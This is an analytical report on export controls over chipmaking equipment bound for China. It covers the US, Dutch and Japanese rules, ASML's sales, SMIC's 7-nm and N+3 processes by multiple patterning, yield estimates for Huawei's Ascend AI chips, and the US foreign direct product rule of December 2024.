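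The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March 2023, published the rules on 30 June and applied them from 1 September. The rules cover certain deposition tools and ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards. Exporters need a licence for any destination outside the European Union, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that advance notice would give companies time to adapt, but it also gave Chinese buyers that time.

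Deliveries of the newer machines also continued after the September date, because ASML held a licence to ship two of its best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, during 2023. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on 1 January, disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of that licence, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. For the others, the licence lasted until the end of 2023, almost 15 months after the first US rules.

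### The fight over the older immersion machines

The Dutch rules of 2023 left out ASML's older immersion machines, including the NXT:1980Di. The 1980Di matters because it is accurate enough for multiple patterning, in which a fab builds a fine layer from several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. Its overlay error, the misalignment between one pattern and the one beneath it, is at most 1.6 nm, according to Bits&Chips (2023).

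The US government itself restricted this machine in its rules of October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. The rules added two groups of immersion machines to the US list, those with an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less and those with an error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. For the second, less accurate group, BIS removed the de minimis threshold when the buyer was an advanced-node fab, so any controlled American content brought a machine under US rules.

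BIS exempted such machines if the exporting country had put them on its own control list. Baker McKenzie noted that only Japan qualified at the time. Nikon's exports therefore fell under Japanese controls, while ASML needed an American licence to ship a Dutch machine to certain Chinese fabs. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told analysts that the machine was now off limits for "a handful of fabs" but that most of ASML's Chinese customers could still buy it without a licence.

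The same US rules extended the tool list beyond deposition to etching, cleaning and heat-treatment machines and equipment for making EUV masks. They also restored controls on some equipment that BIS had earlier released. In 2015 BIS had stopped controlling a type of plasma etching machine because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement sold it. The etching machines it listed in 2023 were more precise, and only Wassenaar members made them. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo, partly to track where tools went after export.

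On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government added the 1980i and the older 1970i to its own export control list. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) gave security as the reason. The change also triggered the US exemption, so ASML now had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export these machines (ASML, 2024). More sales needed a licence than before, since the US requirement had covered only advanced-node fabs and the Dutch one covered every buyer outside the EU. But the Dutch government, which now decided on each sale, had published no rule of refusing them.

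By 2026 the US government had also slowed down. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after a committee approved the bill that April, found no substantive change to US tool controls since December 2024. It also found that Dutch and Japanese companies could still service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while American companies could not.

### Three systems compared

The table shows the controls that resulted from the 2022 rules and the 2023 understanding, as they stood after the Dutch change of September 2024.

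| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Listed tools for deposition, etching, lithography and other steps; any US item for an advanced-node fab in China | EUV machines; immersion DUV from the NXT:1970i upwards; certain deposition tools | EUV equipment and 23 types of tool across six steps |
| Countrywide or facility-based | Countrywide for most listed tools; facility-based for other items and for less accurate foreign immersion machines | Neither: a licence for any buyer outside the EU | Neither: a licence for all destinations, with a simpler procedure for 42 |
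| Servicing and the country's own citizens | US persons need a licence to service or otherwise support advanced-node fabs in China | No equivalent for chipmaking | No equivalent for chipmaking |
| Named companies | Entity List, on broad security and foreign policy grounds | No list under export law | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced-node fabs; case by case for allied-owned fabs and for listed tools going to less advanced ones | No published presumption of denial | No presumption of denial, Reuters reported in July 2023 |

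The governments differ mainly in what they can do about a machine that is not on their control lists. Suppose a Dutch tool falls just short of the listed performance, and a Chinese fab wants it for 7-nm chips. The Dutch government would normally have to rewrite its list, for all destinations, to stop the sale. If the tool came under US jurisdiction, BIS could stop the sale by adding the Chinese company to the Entity List or by using its rule on fabs that make advanced-node chips.

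Once a machine is on the list, formally neutral rules can work much like facility-based ones, because Dutch and Japanese officials can approve a licence for one Chinese fab and refuse it for another. The partial withdrawal of ASML's licence in 2023, for example, affected only some customers. Outsiders cannot easily check how the rules are applied, because the Dutch government does not have to publish its licensing policy.

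Another weakness of the allied systems, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, is that they have nothing like the foreign direct product rule. When Japan began requiring licences in 2019 for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries there, where the rule did not apply. Avoiding controls this way would be harder with a lithography machine, which depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers, but it could work for parts and simpler tools.

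Japan and the Netherlands imposed their 2023 controls under existing laws. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets member states require licenses for exports of unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The 2023 controls contradict the assertion in CSIS's 2026 paper on the MATCH Act that neither government can impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement on its own.

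The allies lack some American powers, but the difference is partly in how governments interpret the powers they have. The US restricts its citizens under a power to prevent support for weapons of mass destruction. The Netherlands and Japan can also restrict services connected with such weapons, but BIS decided that making advanced chips in China could count as a connection, and the allied governments did not. CSIS had expected the Dutch to accept a version of this argument in 2023, under an article of the EU regulation that deals with nuclear weapons and missiles. The Dutch instead used the public security article, which let them require licenses for machines without taking a position on Chinese weapons.

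Kevin Wolf, a former senior official in charge of US export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that, as a result, Dutch and Japanese citizens could keep supporting advanced fabs, their companies would face no equivalent of the Entity List, and they could supply China's own toolmakers. Adding more machines to the control lists does not close any of these gaps.

### What Chinese buyers did with the time

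Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after the US rules of October 2022. The first Dutch controls started almost 11 months after the US rules, and the Dutch licence requirement for the 1980i came after 23 months. Chinese customs data suggest that buyers stocked up during the first part of this period. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, about 72 per cent more than the $2.9 billion it imported in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

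The timing suggests stockpiling, since Japan had just published its list and the Dutch rules were weeks away. But two months is a short period, and the total includes tools for older chips that none of the new rules covered. If Chinese companies were building more fabs for those chips, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

The surge was still visible in ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2024, when China's share was 49 per cent, according to TechNode's *China accounts for nearly half of ASML's Q2 revenue* (2024). In the first quarter of 2023, Taiwanese customers had bought half of the company's machines, according to Techzine's *ASML sells huge amount of chip machines to China*. Caixin Global's *ASML Sees China Sales Normalizing in 2026 After Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2025) puts China's share at 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 and 29 per cent for the whole year. If sales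 were similar in all four quarters, the share averaged only about 23 per cent in the other three.

China's share of ASML's sales was higher in 2024 because other customers bought less. ASML sold machines worth €5.31 billion in the third quarter of 2023, according to its *Financial statements US GAAP Q3 2024*, and €4.76 billion in the second quarter of 2024. If both percentages refer to machine sales, Chinese customers spent about €2.4 billion in the earlier quarter (0.46 × 5.31) and €2.3 billion in the later one (0.49 × 4.76).

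ASML itself gave this explanation, telling China Daily that it had been unable to meet all Chinese demand in earlier years and was now catching up, while customers elsewhere had cut back (Cheng, 2024). Those old orders could still include stockpiling, since a buyer who expects a ban has good reason to order early. The order dates would show how much of the surge was a response to the controls. Orders placed before October 2022 could not have been a reaction to the new US rules, though some buyers may have anticipated them.

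The machines delivered in 2024 were probably less advanced than many of those delivered in 2023, because ASML's licence for its newer immersion models had expired. Most Chinese customers could buy the 1980Di without a licence until September 2024. The Dutch decision to require one therefore came after at least a year of unusually heavy sales, and it did not apply to machines already delivered.

After the surge, China's share of ASML's revenue fell back to 27 per cent in 2025, but the controls had not pushed the company out of the Chinese market. The 2025 figure includes servicing, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but it is close to the 29 per cent share in 2023.

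## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips made on older immersion machines

At the end of August 2023, nearly eleven months after the first broad US rules, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. Its specifications listed satellite calls but gave no details of the processor's power, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the processor, the Kirin 9000s, with a second-generation 7-nm process called N+2. This was the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had seen a Chinese chipmaker use commercially, according to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*.

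Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020, and for the next three years its best phones ran on Qualcomm processors that US rules limited to 4G. The Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on a 7-nm process, ended that dependence. SemiAnalysis had reported in mid-2022 that SMIC was already shipping such chips (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*), so SMIC had worked out a basic 7-nm process before the US tool rules of October 2022.

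Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said the chip was years behind American ones and took this as a sign that the controls were working (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). SemiAnalysis was more impressed. It compared a small processor core in the Kirin with the same core in a 2022 Qualcomm chip, which Samsung had made on a newer process, and found speed and power use about equal, partly because Samsung's process was performing poorly. But an AI data centre needs thousands of large processors, which are much harder to make without defects than the one small processor a phone needs.

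### Printing lines finer than the machine can

In a working fab, an immersion machine can print lines with a half-pitch of about 40 nm, so a line and the gap beside it together take up about 80 nm. Ahmad and Wagner found wiring at this spacing in the middle layers of a recent SMIC chip, which need only one exposure each. The lowest wiring layer had a spacing of 32.5 nm, which no immersion machine can print in a single exposure.

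SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on older immersion machines by multiple patterning. In the version suited to the finest layers, the fab prints lines 80 nm apart, centre to centre, in a temporary material and trims them to a width of about 20 nm. It coats them with an even film, also about 20 nm thick, then etches straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the lines and the floor between them but leaves it on their sides. The fab then removes the original lines, leaving the two side walls of each one, called spacers. This doubles the number of lines and reduces the half-pitch from 40 nm to about 20 nm. If the fab repeats the process with the spacers as the temporary lines and a thinner film, the half-pitch falls to about 10 nm.

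Engineers call one round self-aligned double patterning and two rounds self-aligned quadruple patterning. Fins are the upright silicon ridges that form the transistors. From cross-sections of the SMIC chip, Ahmad and Wagner inferred that the company had printed lines 128 nm apart for the fins and halved the spacing twice to reach 32 nm. The lowest wiring layer also appeared to have taken two rounds, and the two layers above it, at 38 and 40 nm, one round each. TSMC's comparable process, N6, did not use quadruple patterning for its lower wiring.

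Spacers produce only long parallel lines. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to expose the layer again, sometimes more than once, to mark where to cut them. Every round of spacers adds deposition and etching, and every cut adds a mask, an exposure and another etch. These extra steps reduce the number of wafers the same machines can finish and add chances to ruin a wafer that has already been through weeks of work.

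A fab can also split a dense pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. This avoids the spacers, but the second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first.

### Why overlay separates one immersion machine from another

All the machines in ASML's NXT immersion series use the same wavelength and numerical aperture, so a rule based on the finest line a machine can print in a single exposure would treat old and new models alike. The newer models are faster and have a smaller overlay error, which makes them better at multiple patterning. Governments that wanted to restrict only the better machines therefore needed a test based on overlay.

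Suppose a fab prints two interleaved patterns with intended gaps of 20 nm, on a machine with an overlay error of up to 1.6 nm. If both patterns are off by the full 1.6 nm in opposite directions, each gap shrinks or grows by 3.2 nm, or 16 per cent. The same error would change a 10 nm gap by almost a third. Wires that end up too close can short-circuit, and a misplaced cut can sever the neighbouring line.

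The 1.6 nm in this example is the figure for ASML's NXT:1980Di, just above the 1.50 nm limit of the stricter US category. The 0.1 nm difference is less than the width of a silicon atom, and the physics of a 7-nm chip does not change at that limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, consider the 1980 models fully capable of making 7-nm logic, and probably finer chips if someone else pays for the low speed and poor yield. They add that even some SMIC plants could receive these machines.

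Fabs also have ways to work around overlay errors. Spacers grow directly on the sides of existing lines, so the distance between them depends on the film's thickness rather than on a second exposure, although the cuts still have to line up. A fab can also measure each wafer after exposure and, if the pattern is too far off, strip the resist and print again. It can send a wafer through the same machine for all its critical layers, so that the machine's distortions repeat and largely cancel out. These methods take machine time, but they let a fab use a less accurate machine for much of the work that regulators meant to reserve for a better one.

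The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wanted governments to stop relying on this distinction and ban exports of all immersion machines to China. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), most Chinese buyers could still obtain the 1980 in October 2025, a year after the Dutch government began requiring licences for it.

### From wafers to AI chips: an illustrative calculation

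The share of working dies on a wafer, called the yield, depends heavily on the size of the die. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading AI processors. The main model in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 106 such dies but holds only about 80, because rectangular dies waste space at the round edge. The table shows the formula's results for this die, for the 400 mm² die of Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950, and for the 107 mm² Kirin 9000s. The defect densities are illustrative and do not come from SMIC.

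| Die | Dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 107 mm² | about 600 | 540 (90%) | 435 (73%) |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | about 143 | 96 (67%) | 43 (30%) |
| Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² | about 80 | 41 (51%) | 11 (14%) |

Tripling the defect density reduces the number of good dies by a fifth for the phone processor but by almost three-quarters for the large AI die. The same fab can therefore have good yields on phone processors and poor yields on AI chips. Patel and colleagues gave this as the reason SMIC had devoted only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies.

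Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which cites Nikkei, gives fewer than 20,000 for all of China in February 2026, presumably also per month. The estimates may differ partly because the lower one describes output rather than capacity.

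If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month only for 910C dies, it would process 240,000 wafers a year. Each chip needs two dies, so SMIC could make about 1.3 million chips at 11 good dies per wafer, or 4.9 million at 41. With 45,000 wafers a month, the range is 3 million to 11 million. These are upper limits, because SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on the same lines, and packaging the dies with memory causes further losses.

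The reported yields are closer to the lower figure. IFP found estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for current chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported a failure rate of four in five for the dies SMIC made for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. On a 665 mm² die, yields of 5 to 20 per cent correspond to 0.45 to 0.24 defects per square centimetre. Patel and colleagues' claim that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else looks optimistic. At 45,000 wafers a month, even 20 million dies would need a yield of about 46 per cent.

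The model counts every defective die as a loss, but designers can switch off the faulty part of some large chips and sell them as slower versions. Reported yields may or may not include these chips.

### How many AI chips China makes

Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. The output is hard to estimate partly because many of the chips contained dies from Taiwan. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made almost 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which concealed its role by buying through other companies, in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nm wafers through a company called Sophgo. Chips that Huawei assembled from these dies in 2025 add to China's computing power but are not evidence of what SMIC can make.

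The lowest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire compared it with other estimates and built two scenarios of his own.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Method | Dies from TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 200,000 chips | none | Official statement | Not separated |
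| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Model of die supply, yield and memory stocks | Included, from a stock of 2.9 million |
| IFP, October 2025 | Equal to 40,000–146,000 Nvidia B300s | Equal to 62,000–160,000 B300s | Conversion of other analysts' estimates by processing power | Included, with doubt that SMIC had produced in volume |
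| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 in the high case | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case | Scenarios based on public estimates | Not separated; most or all earlier dies may be TSMC's |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 Ascends | 1.5 million | Count of chips that each source of memory could support | Included; stock runs out in 2026 |

The IFP numbers look much lower mainly because they use a different unit. IFP treated five Ascend 910Cs as worth about one B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, so the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips become the 40,000 at the bottom of IFP's range. The 146,000 at the top comes from SemiAnalysis. Some press reports count dies rather than chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarises Bloomberg's account of Huawei's plans for 2026, which gave both 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models.

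A change of unit cannot explain the gap between 200,000 and 805,000 for the same year. Patel and colleagues rejected 200,000 as far too low. Both numbers could be roughly right if US officials had meant only chips with dies made in China, but they did not specify this. McGuire also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. He calls 800,000 twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published 805,000 three months earlier. He attributes to the firm an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which resembles its forecast for 2026. His high case for 2025 is therefore close to the number that both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider most likely.

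Even the higher estimate does not prove that SMIC made many AI dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 653,000 910Cs in 2025, each with two dies, and about 152,000 other Ascends with one die each. Those chips required about 1.5 million dies. The 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 were mostly single-die models and needed at most about 760,000. The total of 2.2 million is smaller than the stock from TSMC, even if a fifth of that stock was lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues did assume that SMIC supplied some of the dies. They expected it to make enough for about 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, though many of those dies would wait for memory, but this was a forecast based on a model of capacity. IFP noted that every known teardown up to October 2025 had found TSMC dies, and thought it possible that SMIC had not yet made Ascend dies in volume.

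The forecasts for 2026 disagree even about whether output would rise or fall. Patel and colleagues expected a fall because China would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which separately limits output, and Chinese suppliers could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI similarly estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but it adds 750,000 of a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower and more plentiful memory. It also adds 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory and 80,000 other chips with smuggled memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads its input, when memory speed matters less.

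Epoch AI's estimate is the best available for 2026 because it is the most recent and accounts for Huawei's actual chip designs. Its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Its figures for smuggled memory are much weaker because they are based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and Epoch AI calls them speculative.

The 1.5 million chips have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so the 1.07 million chips of that series account for about 540,000 H100 equivalents. The 430,000 910Cs account for the other 340,000, almost two-fifths of the total, and some of them may still contain TSMC dies. SMIC's contribution could therefore be well below the total.

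These figures are for Huawei alone, except perhaps the official one. The brokerage Bernstein, cited by IFP, estimated that other Chinese designers together added another 50 per cent to Huawei's total in 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put Chinese output at 1 to 4 per cent of US companies' production in 2025 and, like IAPS, at 1 to 2 per cent for 2026.

### SMIC's step towards 5 nanometres

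In December 2025 TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, and identified a new generation of SMIC's process, called N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled-down version of the 7-nm process that remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nm processes.

Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre on the Kirin 9030, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. The Kirin's lowest wiring layer has tighter spacing than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, but that one dimension is not enough to judge the whole process. Apple's low-power core performs 20 per cent better on whole-number calculations than Huawei's fastest core, while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

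A further process, N+4, could in theory reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5-nm generation, which Huawei used for a phone processor in 2020. SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on more layers, and Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be a harder step than N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 in an AI chip planned for late 2028.

Experts disagree about whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that it was not, because a new DUV-dependent process would yield too few large dies. However, SMIC already makes the Ascend 950PR on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI dates the start of mass production to the first quarter of 2026. SMIC may be accepting yields that a commercial chipmaker would reject, but Huawei has also improved yields by shrinking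 the dies. In the illustrative table, at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, shrinking the die from 665 to 400 mm² raises the number of good dies per wafer from 11 to 43, which is about 2.4 times as much working silicon by area. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* had suggested combining smaller dies with advanced packaging to achieve reasonable yields.

Because its dies are smaller, Huawei's 950 has less processing power on paper than the 910C it follows, which is unusual for a new generation. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC struggles to make large dies and that TSMC may have supplied most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI also thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. The design is better evidence about SMIC's yields than most published percentages, because Huawei knows the actual yields and had good reason to keep the larger die if SMIC could make it cheaply.

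SMIC and Huawei also show signs of improvement. SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would grow 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September Huawei brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. McGuire had used the original date, late 2027, to argue that Huawei was two years from beating Nvidia's H200. But an earlier launch doesn't show how many chips SMIC can deliver.

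### Higher costs and fewer chips

SMIC still made advanced chips under the controls, but the controls raised its costs and limited its output. Its process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 but needs more patterning steps because SMIC has no EUV machines. Low yields also raise costs. If a wafer costs the same, a yield of 14 per cent makes each good die almost four times as expensive as a yield of 51 per cent.

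China's government can pay the extra cost, but spending more does not quickly remove the limit on volume. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's quality-adjusted capacity for logic chips at 7 nm and below in 2025. With yields of 60 per cent for the United States and its partners and 12.5 per cent for China, the effective advantage rose to at least 170-fold.

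The tool controls do not fully explain this, since SMIC trailed TSMC before the controls began and a newer process usually has more defects, whatever machines the fab uses. TSMC also began making 7-nm chips without EUV, in 2018, so SMIC was using a method already shown to work. The controls matter more as processes advance, because SMIC could not switch to EUV as TSMC could.

It is also uncertain whether logic dies or memory held back Chinese output more in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI still regards memory as the main bottleneck. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described SMIC's limited 7-nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese designers than their design skills. Both may be true for different customers. A chip like the 950PR that avoids scarce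 memory still needs logic dies, so Huawei's way around the memory shortage puts more pressure on the supply of logic dies.

SMIC has profited from the shortage. In the second quarter of 2026, its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity and its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Net profit almost tripled to $479 million. SMIC could raise its prices because US rules keep Chinese AI chip designers away from TSMC, leaving them little choice but SMIC. Revenue reached another record of $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These results cover all of SMIC's products, most of them far simpler than AI processors, so they don't show whether its 7-nm lines make money.

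SMIC may not remain the only source, since Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the chipmaker Hua Hong on the government's instructions. According to TrendForce, China wants to raise its output of 7-nm and 5-nm-class wafers to 100,000 a month within one to two years, about five times the level of early 2026. That would require at least 40 immersion machines, based on the earlier estimate that one machine could finish at most 30,000 such wafers a year, and considerably more in practice. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, so meeting the target depends heavily on how many of the machines already in China its advanced fabs can use.

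## The December 2024 US rule on foreign-made tools and its exemptions for allies

SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers must add tools to expand, and in 2024 they were still buying many of them from plants outside the United States. On 2 December 2024, BIS issued a rule to control those sales. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, software or chips.

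Under the new rule, the United States claimed authority over almost any modern chipmaking tool bound for certain Chinese buyers, wherever it was made. But BIS required no licence for most shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, where the main foreign suppliers are based.

### How a tool built abroad comes under US rules

A tool shipped from the United States always falls under US rules. For a tool built elsewhere, the exporter has to check four tests, and meeting any one can bring the tool under those rules. Three of the tests come from the foreign direct product rule, and one is based on the de minimis threshold.

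The exporter first asks whether the tool is the "direct product" of US technology or software. Technology here means information, such as design drawings and process instructions. If an American company's plant in Malaysia builds an etching machine from drawings made in California, the machine meets this test. A machine that a Japanese company designed itself may not meet it.

Under the next test, a tool is covered if the plant that built it, or a piece of equipment essential to the tool's production, is itself a direct product of US technology, regardless of where that equipment was built. The US technology in question is mainly for chipmaking equipment. Every fab is full of such equipment, but a factory that assembles etching machines may have little of it, so this test suits chips better than tools.

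The third test, which BIS added in December 2024, covers a tool if it contains something that such a plant made, which in practice means a chip. Suppose a Japanese company designs an etching machine without American help and fits it with a control chip from Taiwan. If the Taiwanese fab used an American deposition machine to make the chip, the whole etching machine can fall under US rules. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) singled out this test as especially broad.

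BIS went further and told exporters to presume that any chip meets the test, because its supply-chain data had shown that American tools were common in fabs everywhere and because it counted packaging and testing as part of producing a chip. Even one chip in a listed tool is therefore a "red flag", a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. Modern chipmaking tools need chips to run, so the presumption affects nearly all of them.

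The last test is the share of US content. The December rule lowered the de minimis threshold, normally 25 per cent for China, to zero for listed tools that contain a US-origin chip and are bound for a destination or company that the new rules cover. The third test applies only to chips made outside the United States, so without this change the rules might not have covered a tool with a chip made in Texas, even though they covered the same tool with a chip made in Taiwan.

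If a tool meets any of these tests, whether it needs a licence depends on the type of tool, the buyer and the country of shipment.

### Two rules and a longer list of tools

BIS wrote two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools. One covers the most specialised tools when they go to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much wider range of tools, including quite ordinary ones, but only when a specially marked company on the Entity List is involved in the sale.

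In December 2024, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List and gave nine of them, along with seven companies already listed, a mark called Footnote 5, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS had used an earlier footnote in 2020 to stop TSMC and other foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei. The 140 additions included fabs, toolmakers and investment companies, some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to Faegre Drinker.

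| | Countrywide rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those used only or mainly for advanced chips | Most other chipmaking tools, including older types |
| Buyers covered | Anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | The 16 marked companies, when they take part in the sale or the item goes into equipment they make or buy |
| De minimis threshold | Zero if the tool contains a listed US-origin chip | Zero if the tool contains a listed US-origin chip |

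Morgan Lewis counts 24 types of tool and three types of software under the new controls. Several are for stacking memory chips. One type of etching machine on the countrywide list cuts the deep holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in high-bandwidth memory. BIS listed only machines that cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. It chose these limits because it believed older processes did not need such machines.

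Other entries cover products for multiple patterning, which SMIC uses to make 7-nm chips on immersion machines. They include equipment that measures the overlay between patterns to better than 0.5 nm, machines that deposit the carbon masks needed for etching fine patterns, and software that splits a dense design between several exposures. BIS also listed upgrades that raise the output of restricted DUV machines. Its earlier rules had concentrated on lithography machines, but a fab that already owns one still needs these other products to get fine patterns and good yields from it.

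The same set of rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, contributing to the shortage that later held back Huawei's AI chips. The restrictions covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area, which included every type then in production. Licence applications for sales to Chinese companies faced a presumption of denial.

The package also loosened some controls. BIS moved seven items, including certain etching, annealing and cleaning machines and the less accurate immersion machines, from the countrywide list to a new category aimed at Footnote 5 companies. It had concluded that fabs also used these machines for older chips and that a countrywide requirement was not justified. An American supplier no longer needed a licence to sell such a machine to an unlisted Chinese fab making older chips, though the controls on advanced-node fabs still applied.

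BIS also let suppliers send less sensitive equipment without a licence to one company on the Entity List that was not producing advanced-node chips. Suppliers had to notify BIS 45 days in advance, report each installation and confirm every year that the fab was not using the equipment for advanced chips. BIS expected 306 advance notices a year, which suggests a substantial trade.

BIS also gave toolmakers more time to move their supply chains out of China. Chinese suppliers had temporary permission to make less restricted parts for American and allied toolmakers, and BIS extended that permission to the end of 2026.

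### The exemption for 33 countries

Exempt countries include Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and most of the European Union. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt. A company that ships from an exempt country generally needs no US licence under either new rule, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

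BIS said it exempted these countries because they belong to multilateral export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control the tools that concern the US. It did not require them to have used that authority. If BIS added a type of tool to the US list and Japan did not add it to its own, a Japanese company could still ship that tool to a Footnote 5 fab without a licence from either government.

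Countries not on the list can also be exempted from the countrywide rule, but they must first have "equivalent controls", which BIS defined as putting the tool on their own control list and applying the same licensing policy. This is a harder test, and Japan and the Netherlands might have failed it, since neither had published a presumption of denial. Their exemption was based on the controls they could impose, whereas South Korea, which was not on the list, had to match US policy first.

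The stated reasons don't explain why South Korea was left out of the exemptions, because it also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS may have doubted that South Korea could or would restrict tools beyond the arrangement's list, but the rule does not discuss this.

A more political explanation is that the United States wanted to keep the cooperation it had negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands in 2023. ChinaTalk describes the United States adopting stricter controls first and giving those two governments time to follow, and the exemption fits that pattern. It also left BIS with an easy way to apply pressure, because the United States had already claimed authority over Japanese and Dutch tools and could require licences for them by removing the two countries from the exemption list. The MATCH Act would use the same foreign direct product power against allies that did not align their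 controls.

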